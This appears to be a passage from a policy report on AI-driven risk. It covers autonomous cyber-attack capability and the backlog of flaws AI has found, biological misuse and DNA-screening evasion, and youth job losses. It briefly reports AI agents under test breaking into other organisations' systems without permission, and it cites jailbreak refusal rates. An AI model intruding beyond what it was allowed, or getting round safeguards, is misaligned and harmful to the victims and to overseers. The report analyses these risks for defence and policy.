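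Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it is unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. This is partly because only six of the test's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the institute could not tell how much further the model could go. The tasks also cover narrow skills, such as analysing a program without its source code, rather than whole attacks. The firm Lyptus Research made a similar estimate with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, it found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, although it used a 50 percent success rate.

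The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending them and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder simulation with much stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. "It was solved the first time we used it," AISI said, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

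AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or human help could improve it. But a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no people responding to the attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or avoid a capable security team. The NCSC also said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that many real networks may nevertheless be less secure than the simulated one.

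### Finding flaws and fixing them

These tests measure attack, so they can't settle the offence–defence balance, which also depends on how much the same models help defenders. Finding a flaw is useful to both sides. An attacker can start exploiting it straight away, but the software's developer has to confirm that it is real, write a fix, check that the fix doesn't break anything else and release it. Every customer then has to install it. AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than these later steps.

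Anthropic's public count of flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse, shows the delay. The May figures come from a copy kept by Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
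| Of those, fixed as far as Anthropic knows | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months, the share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled, but the backlog of unfixed flaws tripled. Anthropic reported between six and seven flaws for every one that maintainers fixed. By November it had collected nearly 38,000 possible flaws, most of which nobody outside the company had checked.

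The delay comes mostly from a shortage of people. Outside security firms reproduce many of the findings before Anthropic reports them, and volunteers maintain much of the software. In its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to slow down to give them more time to write fixes.

Companies that maintain their own code have moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A fast takeoff would therefore be most dangerous for software with many users but few people paid to maintain it.

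The backlog may be less alarming than it looks, because some of the findings are minor or mistaken. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings five months into the project. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. He also found that Anthropic had withdrawn more findings than its itemised list showed as fixed. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports, only one of which described a real security flaw.

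Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but his comparison uses Anthropic's own published records. Those records were inconsistent, with the dashboard giving 421 flaws as fixed when the itemised list showed 202. By November, outside reviewers had confirmed that 94 percent of the findings they checked were real bugs, though not necessarily serious ones. Anthropic had also sent maintainers more than 3,000 reports that outside reviewers hadn't checked. The fixes are probably undercounted, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

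### When more investment favours defence

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that growing investment by both sides can favor attackers at first and defenders later. Early on, defenders leave many gaps, and attackers who search harder find more of them. With enough investment, defenders cover nearly all the gaps, so further searching gains attackers little.

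A simple model illustrates this for software. Suppose each side has the same chance, p, of finding any given flaw, and defenders fix a share f of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. The share of all flaws that attackers can use is then

p × (1 − f × p)

| Chance that each side finds a flaw (p) | Usable by attackers if defenders fix everything they find | If they fix half | If they fix one in eight |
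|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 38% | 47% |
| 90% | 9% | 50% | 80% |
| 99% | 1% | 50% | 87% |

If defenders fix everything they find, the danger peaks when p is 50 percent and nearly disappears by 99 percent. If they fix only a share f in time, Garfinkel and Dafoe's reversal happens in this model only when f is more than half. Below that, every improvement in the search helps attackers. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the reported vulnerabilities by November, although many of the reports were too recent for that to be a fair measure of f.

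The model assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so attackers will seldom know of a flaw that defenders have missed. That helps defenders only if they fix the flaws they find. If both sides found the same flaws and defenders fixed one in eight, attackers could still exploit seven-eighths of them.

New software gives defenders a better chance. A developer can search a program for flaws before selling it, so every customer gets the repaired version and f is close to 1. For this reason, Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make software much safer in the long run, but it considers the period before then risky. That period could be long because so much old software is already in use.

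A fast takeoff could shorten the dangerous stage if repairs kept up, because p would rise quickly past the point where attackers gain most. If repairs didn't keep up, f would fall as p rose, and the stage might not end. In a report on automated AI research, the US think tank IFP considers a case in which jumps as large as Mythos Preview arrive every week or every day. Developers who need two weeks to repair a flaw would then see at least two stronger models appear before they finished the first repair. Each stronger model might also find flaws that the last one missed in software defenders thought they had secured.

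### The exposure window after Mythos

The exposure window is the time defenders need to prepare minus the time attackers need to get the capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the attackers' delay. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested, roughly matched leading closed models released about 4 months earlier on narrow tasks and nearly 7 months earlier on simulated networks. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

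Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer can't withdraw it. Open-weight models are also often cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, and both models got about equally far.

If open-weight models had kept lagging closed ones by the same amount of time, attackers would have had an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns that open-weight developers may not match a jump that large so quickly. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the newest closed models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and a report by The Decoder.

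Anthropic's May update reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch. By convention, researchers who find a flaw wait about 45 days after a fix is released before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch. If everyone installs it by then, defenders have closed the flaw about two months after it was found. If maintainers take the full 90 days that the convention allows and users take another 45, defenders need about four and a half months.

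Clearing the whole backlog would take much longer. Each month between May and November, maintainers fixed about 99 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. At that rate, they would need another 45 months to fix the 4,458 that remained in November, or about 52 months counting from April, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

| What defenders have to fix | Time needed by defenders | Exposure window if attackers need 4 months | If attackers need 7 months |
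|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw, patched quickly | 2 months | none | none |
| One flaw, patched just in time | 4.4 months | about 2 weeks | none |
| The backlog of November 2026 | 52 months | 48 months | 45 months |
| Equipment that nobody can update | never finished | no end | no end |

The two-week figure is probably too optimistic. When Anthropic gave that figure, developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported, so the average presumably leaves out the flaws that take longest to fix. The backlog calculation is too pessimistic if many of the remaining flaws are trivial, but even if only half of them mattered and maintainers worked on nothing else, fixing that half would take nearly two years.

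The last row is a problem for hospitals and factories, which often keep expensive machines long after the maker has stopped updating the software. The NCSC advises organisations to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them properly. It also tells organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", far shorter than the conventional 90 days. A large software company might manage this, but a small hospital that has to test each update on its own equipment probably couldn't.

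Some defences work without a patch. An organisation can disconnect systems that don't need the internet, protect administrators' accounts, watch for intruders and practise restoring its data from backups. The NCSC recommends all of these and acknowledges that none is new. Because these measures also work against attacks that use unknown flaws, they are the best preparation for a jump that leaves no time to fix software.

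Attackers who manage to misuse a developer's own service don't have to wait for an open-weight release, so their delay is close to zero.

### Damage so far

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers it believed to be working for the Chinese government had used Claude for espionage. They targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about five months after this disclosure, so attackers did not need a model that strong to automate most of a campaign.

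A series of attacks on governments followed in the autumn of 2026. The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October and temporarily shut down several applications, most of which were working again by 19 November. In late November another attack forced parts of Britain's welfare and pensions department offline. Canada's foreign ministry found a breach in its export permit system on 25 November and restored the system three days later, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Italy and Switzerland also warned of autonomous AI attacks on organisations in critical sectors, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026).

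The disruption from these attacks mostly lasted days or weeks. The Canadian government said that many of the techniques and flaws were already well known, and that AI helped attackers find and use them more quickly. So the immediate danger may come more from old flaws that organisations haven't fixed than from flaws that only the newest models can find. Canada did not say who was responsible or whether the attackers had taken any information, so the full damage may not be clear yet. Agents that AI laboratories were testing also broke into other organisations' systems without permission during 2026.

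In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", a level in OpenAI's safety rules. In September, Astra became the first model to receive that rating. The rating concerns what Astra could do rather than damage it has done. According to Mathrubhumi, it means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance.

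Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on outside tests, gives a more limited picture in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 34, but it still failed more than six in ten.

OpenAI released Astra with safeguards. It reports that in tests that tried to get around them, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, so preventing misuse depends heavily on whether OpenAI notices and blocks people who keep trying. The company says it applies stricter limits and closer monitoring to accounts it considers high-risk.

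Figures for financial losses lag behind the attacks. The FBI normally publishes its annual count of reported losses from internet crime the following spring, so its count for 2026 will not appear until 2027. The 2024 count was $16.6 billion, about a third more than in 2023, but that rise came before any of these models existed, and the total includes many frauds that involve no hacking. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cyber crime at around $500 billion a year but says it is hard to estimate. Even several billion dollars of extra damage from AI would be hard to see in a total that large and uncertain.

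The Epoch Times' *Canada Admits AI-Wielding Hackers Have Been Inside Its Networks For Weeks* (2026) lists a $6 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance among AI-related incidents but doesn't explain what part AI played. The theft is therefore weak evidence of losses caused by AI.

NotPetya, one of the costliest cyber attacks on record, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The attackers did this without modern AI. By Anthropic's estimate, ordinary cyber crime costs about as much every week, but much of the damage from NotPetya fell on a few companies within days.

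An attack on systems that the whole economy shares could cost far more. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a hypothetical attack on a major financial payments system and estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, about 350 times as much as NotPetya. That is still less than 1 percent of world output over the same period. The estimate measures only lost output, so it leaves out any deaths from an attack that also disrupted hospitals or power supplies.

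## How far laboratory work limits biological misuse

AI can speed up the informational parts of making a biological weapon, such as finding published research, planning, designing molecules and working out why an experiment failed. It can't supply hands-on laboratory skill or restricted materials, or make cells grow faster. How much protection these limits give depends on where people who try usually fail.

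Seth Donoughe, a scientist at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, says in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that people have tried to make biological weapons a fair number of times, and that a lack of expertise was one of the major reasons they failed. A model can put some of that expertise into words, but the rest is tacit knowledge that people get only through practice, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy.

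### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of whether AI can turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent four hours a day for eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They had to learn the techniques and choose the materials on their own for five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Some participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' filters against dangerous questions turned off.

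Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made people worse, and the trial was too small to show that AI didn't help. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and it would have missed a tripling more than one time in four.

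After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate handicap to a more than twofold benefit. The pooled analysis is weaker evidence than one chosen in advance, but other results also point to a small benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it learned to keep cells alive about six days sooner than the other group.

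The trial was easier than a real attempt because it supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate exercises. Even the nine people who finished had therefore not shown that they could carry out a whole project alone. But the trial was also harder in some ways, since participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

### Better than virologists on paper

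The models in the trial were already outperforming experts on written questions. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped to develop, test-takers read about an experiment that has gone wrong and identify the most likely cause. TIME reported in April 2025 that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent. An organiser of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), says that o3 beat 94 percent of the experts. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, later models have scored between 55 and 61 percent, level with teams of the top human virologists.

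The questions are deliberately obscure, and an expert in a real laboratory can repeat the experiment or ask a colleague, so an average of 22 percent doesn't mean that virologists are bad at their work. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Some published scores cover only part of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives results only for the questions without images, although most questions have them.

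AI helps novices with written work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. But people don't get the full benefit of what a model can do. Novices who took the virology test with AI scored 28 percent, well below what o3 had scored alone.

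### Why the tests and the laboratory disagree

Hong and colleagues suggest that the written tests overstate the models' ability because experts write the questions. Experts know which details matter and can tell when an answer looks wrong, whereas a novice may leave out the important detail and then follow bad advice for a week. Two in five people in the AI group never showed the models a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because videos show the hand movements.

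The trial only partly supports the idea that AI gives novices the knowledge they need and that they then fail for lack of manual skill. Keeping cells alive takes careful handling, and experts had expected most novices to fail at it, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. It was also the task on which AI seemed to help most. The models did badly on a task that required them to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right materials, which depends on knowledge. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the correct ones.

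SecureBio and the think tank RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Its comparison also shows that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026.

Bad advice caused some of the failures in the trial, and developers improve the advice with each new model, so the trial is less reassuring about newer models than it first seems. If a lack of laboratory skill had caused nearly all the failures, a more capable model would change little. It is unknown how much difference better advice would make, because a participant who received correct instructions might still have failed at the next step.

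### What the trial can say about 2026 models

No research group appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The earlier trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and four new leading models came out while it was under way. The organiser who wrote for METR proposes running such trials about twice a year. Even at that rate, an intelligence explosion could produce several generations of models between trials.

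The best substitute is a survey of forecasters and biologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before they knew it. The median prediction was that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists overestimated by more than generalist forecasters did, with a median of 40 percent. After learning the result, the respondents expected 7 percent to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. These later predictions may be too low, since the respondents may have overcorrected and they answered before the study of the conversations came out.

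AI companies therefore have to choose safeguards without laboratory evidence on their current models. Anthropic uses one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. In its 2026 system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. In June it said that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but still fell short of CB-2. These are Anthropic's judgements about its own products, and they are reasons for caution. They don't contradict the trial, which tested older models and people who had only the resources it supplied.

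The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training. They can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, so AI may help them more than it helped the novices. According to METR, trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run.

The difficulty of laboratory work offers little protection against misuse by state laboratories, which already have skilled staff and equipment. A Greek account of *New York Times* reporting, published by enikos.gr, describes requests about pathogens that Anthropic's models received from abroad, apparently from such laboratories. In the same article, the synthetic biologist Drew Endy says that models like Claude have so far had a fairly limited effect on biological risk. According to the article, models trained directly on DNA and other biological data are the greater worry for the future.

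### The race over DNA orders

Laboratories often buy DNA made to order, which gives defenders a place to intervene. Many manufacturers compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences before filling it. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could defeat this check. The researchers used AI design tools to produce altered versions of hazardous proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the manufacturers' screening software.

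Researchers used AI to design more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins, and biosecurity software missed thousands of them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The researchers then worked with four DNA companies to fix the software, which greatly improved detection, but it still missed a small fraction of the variants. They ran the test entirely on computers and did not make the proteins, so it is unclear how many of the variants would have worked.

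The defenders succeeded this time for reasons that may not always hold. Friendly researchers found the weakness first and withheld the details until a fix was ready. A few companies could then install it as a software update, which is much easier than repairing all the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. But screening works by comparison with known dangers, and an outside scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which newly invented proteins would be harmful is a significant challenge for the future.

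Rules have developed much more slowly than the software. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check both orders and customers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the policy came 15 months after its deadline and takes full effect in October 2027. That is about 26 months later than the government originally planned.

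Researchers who break the policy's rules can lose their funding for up to five years, and the policy also covers machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. But it doesn't cover private buyers, and a lone attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private buyers may decide to screen everyone, but they don't have to. Endy warns in a Chinese news report by 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, that the agency that must test the screening software has a lot to do in a short time and no guarantee of funding.

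### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters, how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The experts' median answers depended heavily on what the institute asked them to assume.

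| Assumption | Median risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a particular virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The safeguards would cut the risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, removing about nine-tenths of the added risk in that scenario. The 1.5 percent figure comes from a different scenario, though people sometimes treat it as the starting point. The safeguards are demanding because developers would have to keep the most capable models closed and make them resistant to tricks that get around refusals, and major economies would have to make DNA companies screen every customer and order. The world does not yet meet those conditions because of open-weight models and the gaps in the American policy.

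The institute found that o3 had already matched a top team on the virology test by April 2025, which most participants had not expected before 2030, but this doesn't show that the yearly risk is now 1.5 percent. The experts presumably took a high score as a sign that AI could help people at the bench. A few months later, novices who had o3 and other leading models did no better on the core tasks than novices without them, so the models helped less in the laboratory than people had expected.

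Parry and colleagues measured how the laboratory trial changed opinions. Among the 65 people who answered both of their surveys, the median forecast of the risk for 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six people lowered their forecast, and the rest left it unchanged or raised it. Respondents said they would raise the figure to 0.7 percent if a later trial found that AI made success on the core tasks five times as likely, and to 1.3 percent if half of all trial participants succeeded. The second figure is close to the other panel's answer to a similar question.

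The individual forecasts behind these medians varied enormously. In the first of Parry and colleagues' surveys, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005 percent or lower, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or higher, at least two hundred times as much. The forecasts also include accidents, such as a leak from a legitimate laboratory, so part of the baseline risk does not come from terrorists. A steady annual risk of 0.3 percent adds up to about 3 percent over a decade, and an annual risk of 1.5 percent adds up to about 14 percent.

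*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers only lone attackers. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent if AI enabled an extra tenth of science graduates to make a fairly complex virus and also helped them plan an attack. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The estimate depends on whether AI can enable that many more graduates to make such a virus, and the only large trial so far found no sign of an effect on that scale.

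### Eleven months to a vaccine

Defensive work has the same bottlenecks. For example, little of the delay in developing Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine came from the part of the work that AI does best.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making a first batch and preparing to test it on people | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
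| Small trials for safety and dose | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first result | 27 July–16 November | 112 |
| Final checks and US emergency authorisation | 16 November–18 December | 32 |

If AI had designed the vaccine instantly, Americans could have had it on 16 December instead of 18 December. Designing it in two days depended on years of earlier research into related viruses.

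Moderna's large Covid-19 vaccine trial took time because enough volunteers had to catch the disease to show whether the vaccine worked. Moderna gave about 30,000 people either the vaccine or a placebo, and announced its first result after 95 of them had fallen ill, 90 of whom had received the placebo. A model could help choose places where infections were about to rise, but the trial would still need those infections to produce a result. Manufacture and delivery took longer still, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

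The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut the time it takes to develop a vaccine to 100 days. Most of the time saved would come from work done before an outbreak. Researchers would test prototype vaccines against the virus families most likely to cause epidemics, so that they already knew much about safety and dose. Governments would pay to keep factories and trial sites ready. AI could help a lot with the prototypes and prepare much of the paperwork for regulators, but it would help much less once an outbreak had begun.

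Detecting an outbreak sooner also saves time. If cases double every week, health officials who notice an outbreak two weeks earlier face a quarter as many cases. The Belfer Center at Harvard has proposed monitoring sewage and air across the United States and using AI to combine the results with hospital data. Software can combine the data almost immediately, but someone has to install the samplers. Masks, ventilation and protective equipment could slow an airborne disease before anyone had identified it, if people had already bought them.

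The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab must split its work between research on medicines and vaccines and keeping AI from helping people build weapons.

Rehearsals can reveal the remaining delays without removing them. In 2016 the British government simulated a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and concluded that its plans and capacity would not be enough. In 2019 the US health department ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, in which officials were unsure who was in charge and states struggled to get equipment. Covid exposed many of the same problems within months. AI could make such exercises cheaper and more frequent, but both governments already knew about serious weaknesses and lacked the money or the will to correct them in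 time.

### Which side a faster takeoff would help first

A faster takeoff would improve advice and design before it improved anything physical. Attackers would probably benefit before defenders, because bad advice had helped hold novices back, while slow design had not delayed the vaccine. People who already had some training and access to a laboratory would gain the most.

Defenders also can't use the adaptation buffer as they do in cyber security, because a vaccine company can't make a vaccine matched to a pathogen nobody has seen. It can only make general preparations in that time, and an attacker who chose an unexpected pathogen could make some of them useless.

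The attackers' advantage will probably remain small for a while, because they have bottlenecks of their own. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own. Terrorists who use AI have also chosen easier weapons. University of Cambridge researchers found that Boko Haram militants had used chatbots to help design explosive devices, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). That shows a willingness to use AI for killing. Amodei's case for ranking biology first among the kinds of misuse depends on that willingness, but making explosives doesn't require keeping cells alive for weeks.

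Automated laboratories could weaken this limit most abruptly. If robots carried out experiments that customers ordered over the internet, an attacker would no longer need practical laboratory skills. Researchers could use the same laboratories to test prototype vaccines faster, but trials on people would take as long as before. The operators could check customers and refuse dangerous work, much as DNA synthesis companies do now. If a rule requiring them to do so took as long as the American policy on DNA synthesis, governments would have to begin writing it years before such laboratories became common.

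## How quickly AI could displace workers and unsettle the economy

Job losses show up in payroll records and benefit claims within weeks, so economists have far more data on displacement than anyone has on biological misuse. The data show no sign that AI is putting large numbers of people out of work, but employers appear to be hiring fewer young people for the office jobs AI does best. Economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

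### The missing young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for American employers, to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It ranked occupations by how easily a language model could take over their tasks and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three.

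The headline figure of 19 percent combines these changes. For every 100 young people who had an exposed job in 2022, 89 had one in 2026. If exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, the number would have been 110, and 89 is 19 percent less than 110. Some people may widen this gap twice, because a graduate who now takes a less exposed job instead of becoming a junior programmer lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other.

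The same records contain little sign of wider job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. Experienced workers in exposed jobs kept pace with their peers. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, since young people in those jobs were not leaving or losing them more often than before.

One result links the gap to AI more directly. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it themselves. Employment of young workers fell in the occupations where people most often have Claude do the task, but not in the same way where they mostly use it for help. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

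Other results weaken the case. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI, such as schooling missed during the pandemic, may have hurt educated young people. Or AI may be best at what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

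The gap is also much smaller in the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 points, small enough to be due to chance, compared with 13 points in the payroll sample. The payroll sample includes few very small firms, so some young people may have found work with employers it doesn't cover.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains much of the decline in junior hiring. This is plausible because beginners learn partly by sitting near people who know the job. Many jobs that can be done from home are also ones AI can help with, so a study that looks only at AI may attribute the effects of remote work to it.

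Lambert and Schindler find that high exposure to either AI or remote work, considered alone, predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they consider both together, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply, often to a level they can't distinguish from zero.

The timing also partly supports their view. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Even in September 2023, only 3.7 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America. Economists writing in Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, likewise conclude that remote work has contributed meaningfully to young graduates' difficulties.

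But an early start doesn't explain why the gap kept growing. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose sharply relative to other jobs early in the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30 percentage points. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom by late 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a method close to Lambert and Schindler's to payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in young people's share of new hires. Lambert and Schindler had used online professional profiles and job advertisements, so the disagreement may come from the different data.

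Both explanations could be partly right. Forked Lightning suggests that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate digital tasks, which AI could then take over. In that case, remote work would have hurt beginners first and made them easier to replace later.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compares recent graduates' unemployment in June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. It focuses on summer because many graduates enter the labour market then, and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Fairlie and Wu found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

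Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with a large employment gap. A graduate who can't get a job as an analyst may work in a shop instead, and the unemployment rate treats both jobs the same. The result is good evidence against a sudden crisis for graduates, but weaker evidence on whether they are getting the jobs they trained for.

Studies from other countries also conflict. In France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen much further in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs, according to Bertheau (2026), *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that youth hiring in Canada slowed most in the jobs least exposed to AI.

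| Country and measure, since late 2022 | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States, employment at ages 22–25 | −11% | +10% |
| France, permanent hires at ages 21–29 | −28% | −8% |
| Canada, monthly hiring rate at ages 15–29 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

Germany's figures look more like those of the United States. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations fell from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations grew slightly. But according to the EU agency Eurofound, hiring across the bloc had slowed by similar proportions for younger and older workers. If AI were already the main cause of these declines, its effects would probably be more similar across countries that use the same models.

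### The figures from late 2026

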